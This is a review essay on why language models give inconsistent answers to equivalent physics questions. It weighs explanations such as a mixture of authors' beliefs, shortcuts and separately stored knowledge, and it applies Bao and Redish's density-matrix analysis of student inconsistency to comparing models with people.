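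Even a strong correlation would not show that a language model has the students' misconceptions, because it may have learned about them from what teachers have written. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026) reports that language models were moderately good at predicting the most common wrong answer, but mostly did no better than chance on the least common one. It suggests that this is because educational texts discuss common errors. Such texts rarely mention errors that hardly anyone makes.

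### Physics questions without pictures

Current systems answer most standard physics questions correctly. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro text-only questions from six collections, asking each question four times. The initial scores were often poor, so physicists examined 308 apparent errors. They attributed only 19 to the language model and the rest to faulty questions, answer keys or automatic graders. After corrections, the three models averaged between 85 and 95 percent on collections drawn from public exercises and examinations. Some of those questions may have been in the training text, but high scores on the unpublished Trento test suggest that memorisation is not the main reason the models did well.

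The few remaining errors tend to recur on the same questions. On the undergraduate collection, GPT-5.6-Sol was right in 92.1 percent of attempts and solved 93.9 percent of questions at least once in four attempts. It failed the other 6 percent or so all four times. If every attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of failing, it would have solved nearly all the questions at least once. Fixed tendencies toward particular wrong answers would produce these repeated failures, whether those tendencies came from a popular belief or from something else.

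The recurring errors that Ansari and colleagues describe do not look like popular beliefs. In all four attempts at a question about light passing through two slits, GPT-5.6-Sol used a wavelength it had been told to exclude. In another question, about a projectile that explodes in flight, the model always applied a rule about the projectile's centre of mass to the places where the fragments land. The centre of mass keeps following the original path while all the fragments are in the air, but the rule cannot be applied to the landing points if the fragments land at different times. This mistake is more typical of someone who knows some mechanics than of someone who thinks that motion needs a force.

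*LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that, on questions about quantum field theory, conceptual errors dominated among weaker language models but were uncommon among stronger ones. The stronger models more often miscalculated, answered a different question or gave a familiar textbook result that did not apply. The last kind of error could come from a mixture of beliefs that gives textbook authors too much weight, but it would not resemble beginners' mistakes.

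Even the weaker models do not reliably miss the same mechanics questions as students. In *Scalable Generation and Validation of Isomorphic Physics Problems with GenAI*, Liu, Murch and colleagues (2026) wrote sets of equivalent questions with different stories and numbers, and gave them to more than 220 students and 17 open models with up to 32 billion parameters. Within each of 13 sets, they compared the share of students who got each version right with the share of models that did. The correlations ranged from −0.37 to 0.54.

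In one version that was hard for both the students and Qwen3-32B, a 250-kilogram boat moving at 3 metres per second coasts for 5 metres against a drag of 150 newtons, then stretches an elastic net by 2 metres before it stops. The task is to find the stiffness of the net. The water continues to slow the boat while the net stretches, so the correct stiffness is 37.5 newtons per metre. Qwen3-32B left out the drag during those last 2 metres, which gives 187.5 newtons per metre. The researchers suggest that the students were confused for the same reason, but they recorded only whether each student was right, so the students may have made a different mistake.

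## Causes of inconsistency that involve no disagreement among authors

A language model could contradict itself about physics even if everyone who wrote its training text agreed with Newton. It may have learned about pucks and lifts from different kinds of exercise, with nothing in the network to connect them. It may rely on a shortcut, such as associating the words "going up" with a larger upward force. Or it may have an accurate world model that it doesn't always use. In the tests by Tufino and colleagues, errors also came from misreading pictures and misunderstanding the word "comoving".

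To tell these causes apart, researchers have to change one thing at a time, such as the wording, the context or the training data, and see how the answers change.

### Knowledge tied to one kind of question

Wolfram and Schein (2025), in *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, asked whether GPT-4o's mistakes are consistent with one another. Rephrasing or translating a prompt did not change the mistakes, but substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. Wolfram and Schein concluded that GPT-4o's responses may not reflect a single universal world model.

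The result for languages counts slightly against the mixture explanation. Different people write in different languages, so if GPT-4o inferred an author from the prompt and answered with that author's beliefs, some mistakes would probably change with the language. It looks more as if GPT-4o had a separate stock of knowledge for each kind of question. But people in many countries share the same misconceptions, and post-training may have made GPT-4o answer as the same speaker in every language. A new kind of question can also suggest a new kind of author, as the puck and lift questions do.

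In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that the same network can give different answers depending on how researchers extract them. They asked GPT-J, an early open language model, multiple-choice science questions and also trained a probe to read the answers from its internal activity. Asking directly gave 84.1 percent right answers, the probe gave 88.6 percent, and combining the two gave 90.5 percent, so each method added something the other lacked. They attribute most such disagreements to "different prediction pathways" in the network. The gain from combining was much smaller on their other tests, and part of the probe's advantage came from better-calibrated confidence rather than extra knowledge.

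Recent assistants still have a version of this problem. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked each of ten language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to produce something that met a description and then to judge whether its output met that description. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models averaged 0.89 for a single valid example of a concept, but only 0.60 for a list of examples. The Assistant did both tasks, so a change of speaker is an unlikely cause. More probably, producing examples of a concept and recognising them are partly separate skills.

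### Routes through Manhattan

The clearest evidence that a model can contradict itself without any disagreement in its training data comes from networks trained on consistent data. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a graph of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets and generated routes across it, each written as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. One training set contained only shortest routes, another contained shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic, and a third contained random walks. Every route in all three sets was possible on the same street map.

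Transformers trained on these routes did very well by the usual measures. The one trained on shortest routes found the shortest route between a new pair of points 97 percent of the time. In all three networks, nearly every predicted turn was legal, and a probe could usually identify the current intersection from the network's internal state.

The researchers then chose two routes to the same intersection, with the same destination still ahead. The turns available from there do not depend on how the driver arrived, so the network should accept the same continuations after both routes. This test is much like asking two equivalent questions. They also tested detours by sometimes replacing the network's chosen turn with a random legal one.

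| Training routes | Same continuations after two routes to one place (1 = perfect) | Valid routes without detours | Valid routes with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn | Valid routes with a 10% chance | Valid routes with a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

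The networks trained on shortest routes did poorly on detours, which is not very surprising because their training data contained few roundabout turns. The network trained on random walks had all sorts of turns in its data and did well on detours, yet it still failed the test of equivalent routes half the time.

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the map implied by that network's routes. It contained streets that ran in impossible directions and streets that would have needed flyovers. To test whether the network had learned the right map and only made random slips, they corrupted correct routes at the network's error rate and reconstructed a map from those. The result was much closer to the real Manhattan, so random slips could not account for the network's map.

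The same researchers found similar problems in networks trained on the board game Othello and in language models solving seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every puzzle about three people in three seats when the clues allowed only one arrangement. But when two different sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible. Disagreement among authors doesn't explain this inconsistency, because people don't hold competing theories about how three people can sit in three seats.

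*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that a language model that properly captures incoherent training text should have incoherent beliefs. That may be right, but the Manhattan networks were incoherent after training on perfectly coherent data. Contradictory answers are therefore poor evidence that the sources contradict each other, or that the model has an accurate world model plus some noise. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using language models in economic research, specifically warns against assuming the latter.

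### Orbits without forces

Some of the same researchers later ran a comparable test on physics. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on 10 million sequences of planetary positions, all simulated using Newton's law of gravity. The transformer predicted the positions almost perfectly, even in solar systems it had not seen.

They then trained it further to give the strength of the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. In Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same search recovered Newton's law all five times when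 the researchers applied it to a simple method that had access to the true positions, velocities and masses.

The network had learned to predict orbits without learning anything it could reuse to predict forces. It behaved as if each set of solar systems had a different law, though all its training data followed the same one.

The researchers also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro this way. They gave each model a planet's track with 10 of 450 force values filled in and asked for the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, even though the force is inversely proportional to the square of the distance, so one given value is enough to calculate all the others. But the prompt did not say that the values were forces, so the models may have learned this law and failed to recognise that it applied.

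The orbit network's failure also depended on its design. It had received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, so it had to learn that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, used ordinary numbers instead and added noise during training. A transformer given a long stretch of the orbit then learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler did. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it learned to represent Newtonian forces. Training on prediction therefore need not produce incoherence, and changes to a model's design and training can cure it without a change of authors.

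Current language models can often write down an explicit world model on request. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), five models wrote programs describing the rules of games. Of the 134 valid programs, 28 matched the reference version exactly. The mismatches arose mostly because the models added structure that the reference did not have. On open-ended situations, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each produced a valid program in all 27 attempts, while the other three models did so in 16 or 17. A language model that wrote a program about forces and ran it for both the puck and the lift would apply the same rules to both, even if the rules were wrong. However, it is not guaranteed to use such rules when it simply answers a question.

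### Shortcuts triggered by wording

A shortcut relies on something that usually accompanies the right answer but does not determine it. *LLMs and World Models, Part 1* gives the example of a network that classified photographs of skin lesions and was more likely to label a lesion malignant if the photograph contained a ruler. In the lift example, a model could rely on the word "up" in the same way.

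*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday problem could make both people and language models more or less accurate, even though the problem should draw on the same world model either way. Different language models made very similar errors. People also tended to repeat their own errors when given the same problem again, so inattention cannot fully explain those errors.

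Shortcuts are hard to separate from a mixture of human beliefs, because if people take the same shortcuts, a language model could have learned them from what people wrote. But one person who takes these shortcuts could write both the right answer and the wrong one, so the contradiction would not require two authors who disagree.

The results of an earlier study, *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation* (2024), fit the mixture explanation better. Slight changes in wording could switch a language model from agreeing with a statement to disagreeing with it. This happened most often with controversies and misconceptions, which are the topics on which authors disagree. Shortcuts alone do not obviously explain this pattern. But a language model is probably least certain about such statements, so almost any disturbance could change its answer.

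### Pulleys and a world model that works some of the time

Robertson and Wolff (2025), in *LLM world models are mental*, tested four language models from 2023 and 2024 on pulley systems. The models saw each system only as code in a drawing language and had to estimate its mechanical advantage, the factor by which the system reduces the force needed to lift a weight.

The true mechanical advantages ranged from 1 to 5, and the models gave the exact value 23 to 26 percent of the time, slightly better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Their estimates tended to rise with the true value. The estimates depended mainly on the number of pulleys and hardly at all on irrelevant details such as rope thickness or ceiling height. Counting pulleys is a sensible shortcut, since systems with more pulleys usually have a greater mechanical advantage.

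Next, the researchers paired each working system with a jumbled one that had the same number of pulleys, so the models could not find the answer by counting pulleys. On average, the models picked the working system 81 percent of the time. Their explanations were much worse. In one case, GPT-4 picked the right system, but its explanation was that this system had more pulleys, when both had three. It seems to have used information about the layout that did not appear in its explanation.

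But that information was crude. In a third test, the parts of the faulty system were properly connected, but pulling the rope transferred no force to the weight. GPT-4o picked the working system 55 percent of the time and Claude 3 Opus 46 percent. Success on a pair did not predict success on the same pair with left and right swapped, as it should have if a model understood only some of the systems.

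Robertson and Wolff consider this mixed support for the view that language models reason with world models. A rough sense of whether a diagram looks orderly would explain the second and third results at least as well as a good model of pulleys used unreliably. An error that disappears when the language model has more room to reason would be better evidence of unreliable use. GPT-5.2's errors about the falling pendulum disappeared in that way, although a shift towards better-informed authors could also explain this.

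### Contradictions within one context

The mixture explanation predicts far fewer contradictions when both questions are in one context, as the invented numbers for the puck and the lift showed. For an ideal predictor at a temperature of 1, the rate in a single context is

P(contradiction) = Σ w(a) c(a)

where w(a) is the weight of author a and c(a) is the probability that this author would contradict themselves on the two questions. Since this is an average, the predictor cannot contradict itself more often than its most inconsistent author does.

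Yet language models have contradicted themselves within one context in ways that few authors would. ChatGPT did so when Gregorcic and Pendrill asked it about the teddy bear, as did GPT-3 in the story about grilled cheese. Andreas concedes that real language models would not make such errors if they inferred authors as cleanly as his small network did.

He replies that the inference is imperfect. Training text rarely comes with a description of its author's beliefs, and networks that must discover such hidden causes on their own often learn the wrong ones. A person's beliefs also would not fit in the few thousand tokens that a 2022 language model could read at once, though that limit has since risen greatly. A network also performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, which may be too little to work out what an author would conclude about a new case.

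This is plausible, but if failed inference can explain every contradiction within a context, no contradiction can count against the prediction. A better test would vary how much the context reveals about the author. Contradictions about the lift should be rarer after ten answers by the same physicist than after one. If a language model stored its knowledge of lifts separately from its knowledge of pucks, nine more answers about pucks should make little difference.

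The mixture explanation better accounts for the effects of direct cues about the speaker. Andreas describes an experiment by Lin and colleagues on TruthfulQA's questions about popular falsehoods. With an ordinary prompt, about 38 percent of answers were truthful. That rose to 58 percent when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20 percent when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions. Telling a language model to be careful might also help if it uses its knowledge unreliably, but it is hard to see why conspiracy theories about other subjects would make its answers less truthful if it merely stores its knowledge in separate places.

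### An explanation that can fit anything

A defender of the mixture explanation can attribute any contradiction to an author who believed both sides of it, like the O-type authors in Andreas's encyclopedia. For two questions that each have a right and a wrong answer, four imaginary authors are enough. One gets both right, one gets both wrong, and the other two each get a different one right. If each author's weight equals how often the language model gives that author's pair of answers in one context, the mixture fits perfectly. Twenty questions would require at most 2²⁰ authors, or about a million. But a mixture built this way would fit any other answers equally well, so the fit doesn't explain why the model gave these ones.

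Voting makes the problem worse because, near zero temperature, a mixture can produce contradictions that no author holds. Even a set of answers that nobody would write therefore does not rule out a mixture.

To test the explanation, researchers need evidence of inconsistent authors that doesn't come from the language model's own answers. The Maryland students who got the sphere right and the lift wrong show that inconsistent people exist. Suppose that, in texts covering both topics, 30 percent of authors treat the puck correctly and the lift incorrectly. If a language model did the same in about 30 percent of single contexts at a temperature of 1, the mixture explanation would have passed the test. If the model did so 60 percent of the time, something else would have to be contributing.

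Inconsistency may well have more than one cause, and some tests would hide this. Suppose that the language model has learned the mixture of beliefs about the puck and the lift, and that an unrelated slip, such as a misread number, reverses one answer in ten. In separate contexts, the slips raise the rate of contradictions only from 48 to 49 percent. In a single context, they nearly double it, from 9.5 to about 18 percent, even if the model treats a reversed first answer as evidence about the author. Testing only in separate contexts would therefore be unlikely to reveal the slips.

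### Removing a belief system from the training text

The most direct test would be to train a new language model on text with one belief system removed and see whether the contradictions disappear. A new model is necessary because telling an existing one to ignore what it has learned is not enough. According to *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of language models for studying the past, instructing a current model to behave as if its training had ended earlier does not reliably remove later knowledge.

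In a sense, the Manhattan networks already provide such a test, because they were incoherent even though their data never contained a conflicting map. Krestnikov's mathematics networks are closer to the case of conflicting authors. They gave more right answers when random errors replaced the coherent false rule, but he measured accuracy, not contradictions.

Language models trained only on old text lack whole theories. *GPT-1905* was trained on English text published before 1905, so its training data doesn't include special relativity. A related model, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, had extra training on physics texts from before 1900. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, a larger model trained on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters, was trained on text published before 1931.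 Its model page, *talkie 13b* (talkie-lm), also offers a second model with the same design and amount of training computation, for comparisons with modern models.

Relativity would make a good subject for the experiment. If two spaceships approach each other, each at 0.6 times the speed of light as seen from Earth, adding the speeds gives 1.2 times the speed of light. Einstein's formula gives 1.2 / (1 + 0.36), or about 0.88. Modern text contains both rules, so a model trained on it might use one rule for spaceships and the other for an equivalent question about particles. Text from before 1905 contains only the first rule, so if the mixture explanation is right, a twin trained only on that text should make the same mistake on both questions.

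Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and it would be difficult to do well. Filters for old text miss some later material. Luo and colleagues point out, for example, that Talkie can name the US president of 1936. The historical models are also weak. On ARC-Easy, a test of simple school science, TypewriterLM scored 43 percent and Talkie 56 percent, compared with 77 percent for Qwen3-4B, a smaller modern model. Such weak models will often contradict themselves, whatever the people who wrote their training text believed.

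A historical model would not settle the question about the lift either, because people already believed long before 1905 that motion needs a force. Researchers would have to find and remove that idea from modern text document by document, then train one language model on the filtered text and another on an equal amount of unfiltered text. The table shows what each explanation predicts for this test and the others if it is the only cause.

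| Explanation | Rewording a question | One context or several | Cues about the speaker | Removing one belief system from the training text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of authors' beliefs | The answer changes if the new wording suggests a different author | Fewer contradictions in one context | Answers to many questions shift together | Contradictions between that system and its rivals disappear |
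| Separately stored knowledge | Little change while the kind of question stays the same | About equally many | Little effect | Contradictions remain |
| Shortcuts triggered by wording | The answer changes with the trigger word, whoever seems to be writing | About equally many | Little effect, unless the cue contains a trigger word | Contradictions remain, unless the removed text taught the shortcut |
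| World model used unreliably | Errors come and go, even without rewording | Fewer in one context if the first answer contains useful reasoning | A request for care may help, but answers do not shift to a rival belief | Contradictions remain |

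## Comparing a model with an individual person

Many people use different ideas to answer the puck question and the lift question, so a language model that gets the puck right and the lift wrong may be no more confused than they are. Bao and Redish report that 90 percent of the Maryland students got the question about the lowered sphere right, but only 54 percent got the one about the lift right, and 36 percent answered that the cable pulls harder than gravity.

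These are class totals, but they limit how consistent individual students can have been. If the same students answered both questions, at least 90 − 54 = 36 percent of them got the sphere right and the lift wrong. The share who got exactly one question right must be between 36 and 56 percent.

This makes it less informative to test the mixture explanation by putting both questions in one context. In the earlier example with invented authors, who rarely contradicted themselves, doing so cut the contradictions from 48 to 9.5 percent. A language model that imitated the Maryland students perfectly would contradict itself about 47 percent of the time in separate contexts, and between 36 and 56 percent of the time in one. If a shared context makes little difference, the language model may have failed to connect the two questions, or it may be imitating people who don't connect them either.

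It also matters whether we compare the language model with one student, a class, or the class average. Researchers have not settled which comparison to use. According to the review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), some studies treat a language model as a population of varied responses, while others treat it as a single individual.

### Inconsistency as a property of the student

Bao and Redish propose that the spread of a student's answers over equivalent questions is a property of the student. Different features of a question bring different ideas to mind, and the student may not notice that the ideas conflict. A student who sees a platform and a lift as different kinds of thing may find the two answers consistent. Test theory traditionally treats a score as a true value plus a random error, so a student either knows Newton's first law or does not, and an occasional odd answer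 is noise.

Education researchers disagree about how students' ideas about physics fit together. Andrea diSessa and Jim Minstrell describe students' knowledge as loosely connected pieces, while Alfonso Caramazza, Stella Vosniadou and others describe it as a coherent but mistaken theory. Bao and Redish treat these views as two extremes and think researchers should choose between them by measurement. They cite a study in which trainee teachers moved over many weeks from consistently wrong reasoning, through a mixed stage, to consistently scientific reasoning.

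The mixture explanation is simplest if people hold coherent theories, because a contradiction then usually comes from two different authors.

Bao and Redish caution that the measured spread depends on the test as well as the student. A student might use Newton's law whenever a question mentions laboratory equipment and otherwise think that motion needs a force. This student would look consistently Newtonian on five laboratory questions, consistently wrong on five questions about lifts and buckets, and inconsistent on a mix of the two. A fair comparison between a student and a language model therefore has to use the same questions in the same words.

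Like a language model near zero temperature, this student would always answer the same question the same way and be inconsistent only across different questions.

### Turning answers into a matrix

Bao and Redish measure this inconsistency with five Force Concept Inventory questions about force and motion. They sort the answer options into three groups, depending on whether an option follows from Newton's law, from the idea that motion needs a force, or from neither. They call these ideas "models", but this section uses "ideas" to avoid confusion with language models. A student is in a pure state if they use one idea throughout and in a mixed state if they use several.

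Suppose a student gives two Newtonian answers, two based on the misconception and one that fits neither. The frequencies are 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Bao and Redish represent the student by a vector of their square roots:

u = (√0.4, √0.4, √0.2) ≈ (0.63, 0.63, 0.45)

The vector has length 1 because its squared entries add up to 1. Multiplying every entry by itself and by every other entry gives a table called the student's density matrix. The entry for two ideas with frequencies qᵢ and qⱼ is √(qᵢqⱼ), so the diagonal entries are the frequencies themselves. An off-diagonal entry is zero if the student never uses one of the two ideas, and it reaches its maximum of 0.5 if the student uses only those two ideas, equally often.

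The class matrix is the average over all N students:

D = (1/N) Σ uₖuₖᵀ

where uₖ is the vector of student k and uₖuₖᵀ is that student's matrix. Averaging the frequencies alone would discard the information about which answers came from the same person. The off-diagonal entries keep some of it.

Bao and Redish summarise the class by calculating the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of D. Each eigenvector describes a typical state, and its eigenvalue measures how closely the students' vectors match that state on average. The eigenvalues add up to 1. As a rule of thumb, a largest eigenvalue above 0.65 means that many students have similar states.

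### Two classes with the same totals

Bao and Redish illustrate the method with two imaginary classes of 100 students, who answer four equivalent questions using two ideas, here Newton's law and the misconception.

| | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| What the students do | Half use Newton's law every time, half use the misconception every time | Every student uses each idea on two questions, chosen at random |
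| Newtonian answers to each question | 50% | 50% |
| Diagonal entries of the class matrix | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Off-diagonal entries | 0 | 0.5 |
| Eigenvalues | 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 0 |

The two classes have the same totals, but the first has two groups that disagree, while the students in the second are all equally inconsistent. Factor analysis, a common method that looks for correlations between scores on different questions, would miss what the students in the second class have in common. Because each of them gets exactly two questions right, a right answer to one question makes a right answer to another less likely, and the correlation between any two questions is −0.33. The method finds no dominant factor, which researchers often take to mean that the data contain no pattern.

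A language model that had learned perfectly from either class would give Newtonian answers half the time in separate contexts, so nobody could tell from those answers which class it had learned from. But within a single context, a model trained on the first class would follow two Newtonian answers with two more, while one trained on the second would switch to the misconception for the rest of the test.

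Real classes fall between these extremes. Bao and Redish analysed the answers of 778 students in 14 mechanics classes at Maryland. Half the classes had traditional weekly problem-solving sessions, and the other half had tutorials where small groups worked through guided questions.

| Classes | Newtonian answers | Answers based on the misconception | Off-diagonal entry for these two ideas | Largest eigenvalue |
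|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial, before the course | 27% | 69% | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Traditional, before the course | 27% | 68% | 0.22 | 0.79 |
| Tutorial, after the course | 66% | 31% | 0.28 | 0.82 |
| Traditional, after the course | 46% | 50% | 0.25 | 0.74 |

After the traditional course, the main eigenvector was split almost evenly between the two ideas. Bao and Redish conclude that an individual student was likely to use each idea on about half the questions.

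The matrix does not quite establish this. When two ideas are equally common in a class and the off-diagonal entry is above zero, the main eigenvector is an even split, however few students mix the ideas. If half the students mixed them evenly, a quarter always used Newton's law and a quarter always used the misconception, the off-diagonal entry would be 0.25 and the eigenvalues would be 0.75 and 0.25. Those eigenvalues are very close to the 0.74 and 0.23 that Bao and Redish found.

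Still, at least about half the students must have been inconsistent, using both ideas, because the average off-diagonal entry was 0.25 and one student's entry cannot exceed 0.49 with five questions.

Small samples add further uncertainty. In *Representing uncertainty on model analysis plots*, Smith (2016) calculated error ranges for a class of 85 students. The largest eigenvalue was 0.641, just below the 0.65 rule of thumb, but its error range was 0.540 to 0.762. An eigenvalue calculated from a few dozen runs of a language model would probably be similarly uncertain.

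### What counts as one respondent

When a language model answers a whole test in one context, the transcript resembles one student's answer sheet. When it answers each question several times in separate contexts, the answers can't be sorted into such sheets, because the first answer to one question has no connection to the first answer to the next.

Tufino and colleagues sent every question separately, so the model's answers cannot be grouped by respondent. They warn that the standard deviations they report for GPT-5.2 and the students are not directly comparable. GPT-5.2's standard deviation of 37 percentage points measures how much its accuracy varied from question to question, while the students' 21 measures how much they differed from one another.

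Given the definitions above, joining separate answers at random does not work as a way to build respondents. Suppose a language model gives the Newtonian answer to each of five equivalent questions half the time and the misconception-based answer the other half. The joined answer sheets would split as follows.

| Split of the five answers | Probability | Off-diagonal entry |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 2/32 | 0 |
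| 4 to 1 | 10/32 | 0.40 |
| 3 to 2 | 20/32 | 0.49 |

The average off-diagonal entry is 0.43, and the eigenvalues are 0.93 and 0.07. Bao and Redish count mixing as significant when the off-diagonal entry exceeds half of √(D₁₁D₂₂), where D₁₁ and D₂₂ are the diagonal entries for the two ideas. That threshold is 0.25 here, so the joined respondents look thoroughly mixed. They would look the same whether the language model had learned from the first imaginary class, the second, or coin tosses.

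The invented authors from earlier follow their own view 95 percent of the time, and Newtonians have a weight of 0.6. If an ideal predictor answers all five questions in one context at a temperature of 1, the average off-diagonal entry is about 0.09. If it answers them in separate contexts and someone combines the answers, the entry is about 0.42. The same predictor would seem to imitate a divided class of consistent people in the first case and a class of confused people in the second.

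### How earlier answers affect later ones

When the whole test is in one context, however, a language model's earlier answers can influence its later ones. Students can look back at their answers too, but the effect on a language model can be far stronger. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models a 120-item personality questionnaire, either with each item in a new context or as one conversation. Repeated runs usually agreed more when the items were in one conversation. When the order of the answer options was changed, 45 percent of GPT-4-Turbo's answers stayed the same across three runs with separate items, compared with 91 percent in one conversation. Using one conversation also changed the answers themselves, especially those of the two GPT models.

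The researchers then replaced all the earlier answers in the history with the neutral option, (c). The language models normally chose (c) only two or three times in 120 items. With the altered history, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo chose it 30 to 35 times, and Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B switched to it completely. The last two were also sensitive to the order of the questions. The effect may be weaker for current assistants on physics, because these are old systems and personality items have no correct answer that could counteract the influence of earlier answers.

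If a language model copies its earlier answers, its physics transcript could look more or less consistent than it should. Each idea corresponds to different letters across the five Force Concept Inventory questions. A model that answered "a" every time would be scored as using Newton's law twice and the misconception three times, which would look like a mixed state. A model that copied the idea behind its previous answer would look like it was in a pure state. Researchers could detect both kinds of copying by planting a false first answer, as Sandhan and colleagues did, and checking whether the later answers repeat its letter or its idea.

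Even neutral conversation may change a model's answers. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), language models played patients and filled in a symptom questionnaire. Across 50 separate conversations, 30 percent of the combinations of item and condition produced the same score every time. But over a longer conversation with nine neutral exchanges, the scores of four out of five models rose. A model may therefore answer a question about forces differently near the end of a long physics test than at the start, even if the earlier questions were unrelated.

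### Whether repeated runs behave like different people

Even if each context is treated as a new respondent, the answers may not vary as people's do. Brousse and Radpour (2026), in *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models*, asked 108 people and a post-trained Llama 3.3 to rate how able somebody was, on a scale from 1 to 5, after reading a sentence with "even" or "only". ("Even Mike can bake a cake" suggests that Mike is not a very good baker.) They ran each prompt on Llama 20 times at temperature 1. People's ratings of the "only" sentences varied considerably and averaged 4.31, while Llama gave a 5 every time. In a follow-up on some of the sentences, changing the temperature between 0 and 2 made little difference.

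Brousse and Radpour conclude that sampling one language model many times is not equivalent to sampling many people. *Social Perceptions of English Spelling Variation on Twitter* (2025) suggests that repeated sampling may be closer to asking the same person again and again. Both conclusions fit an assistant that post-training has taught to answer as one speaker. They apply less to a base model, because if the mixture explanation is right, sampling a base model should be closer to drawing a different author for each context.

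A language model may also match a group's average without matching the people in it. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (Franke, Tsvilodub and Carcassi, 2024) studied a simple communication game. For example, a speaker says "blue" when the objects are a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The word literally fits two of the objects. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", so a listener who thinks about the speaker's choice will pick the blue square.

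The researchers collected answers from 302 people on 100 versions of the game, which differed in details such as the colours and the order of the options. They compared these answers with predictions from GPT-3.5 and six LLaMA 2 models. The models' probabilities varied from version to version in ways that people's choices did not. Yet GPT-3.5's most probable answers to each version, averaged over all the versions and rescaled, fitted the overall human choices well. Franke and colleagues describe such a fit as "right for the wrong reasons". For the LLaMA models, whether an averaging method worked depended on the model and on whether the task was to speak or to listen.

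They argue that language models predict variation between questions but not between people, and that temperature is probably a poor substitute for variation between people. Earlier research found that some people consistently interpret such messages literally while others consistently reason about the speaker. The new experiment could not test this directly, because each person played only two rounds as speaker and two as listener. But it shows why a good fit to a class average is weak evidence about individuals, as with the two imaginary physics classes.

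### Comparing retests of people and language models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A comparative study of large language models and human personality traits*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that language models lack the stability of human personality. They gave 60 people seven personality questionnaires twice, two weeks apart, and the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.716 to 0.931. They also ran four language models 100 times on each questionnaire and found variances between 0.97 and 14.62.

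A correlation between two sessions measures whether the people who scored high the first time also scored high the second time, and it depends on how much people differ from one another. A variance over 100 runs instead measures how much one language model's score varies from run to run. Wang and colleagues write that each person's own variance was close to zero, but a high correlation does not imply that.

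For example, the main questionnaire scores extraversion from 12 to 60, and the correlation for this trait was 0.889. If we assume that the 60 people's scores had a standard deviation of 8 points, their variance would be 64, and the part that came from people changing between sessions would be (1 − 0.889) × 64, or about 7. GPT-4o's variance on the same scale was 5.1 and DeepSeek's was 5.9, so both would have been slightly more stable than a typical person. Llama 3.1 8B, at 10.6, would have been less stable.

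The four language models can also be scored the same way as the people, by treating them as a very small class. The means and variances that Wang and colleagues report imply an expected correlation between runs of 0.76 to 0.96 for the five traits on that questionnaire, compared with 0.76 to 0.90 for the people. Four models are too few for a firm estimate, and these four, two large and two small, may differ unusually widely. But on this measure the models look about as stable as people, so the study's main conclusion depends on using different measures for the two groups.

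Treating each language model as an individual works better when a study includes more of them. In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten language models rate over 100,000 words on scales such as morality and emotional intensity. About 17 percent of the variation came from a particular language model's reactions to particular words, beyond any general habit of rating high or low. A language model's unusual ratings on one scale were easier to predict from its own unusual ratings on the other scales than from other language models' unusual ratings. They could separate these effects only because every language model rated every word, just as Bao and Redish's method needs each student to answer the whole group of questions.

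*Can LLMs Simulate Human Behavioral Variability?* (2025) tested 34 language models on a task in which people name words that begin with a given letter. No single model reproduced the full range of human variation, and neither did a combination of them, partly because models from different companies gave many of the same words.

### Which comparisons each design permits

| Design | What counts as one respondent | What researchers can compare it with |
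|---|---|---|
| Each question many times, in separate contexts | Nothing, since only the totals for each question have a meaning | The share of a class that chose each option |
| A whole test in one context, once | The transcript | One student's answer sheet |
| A whole test in each of many contexts | Each transcript | A class of students, or one student who retakes the test |
| A whole test given to several language models | Each language model | Differences between students |

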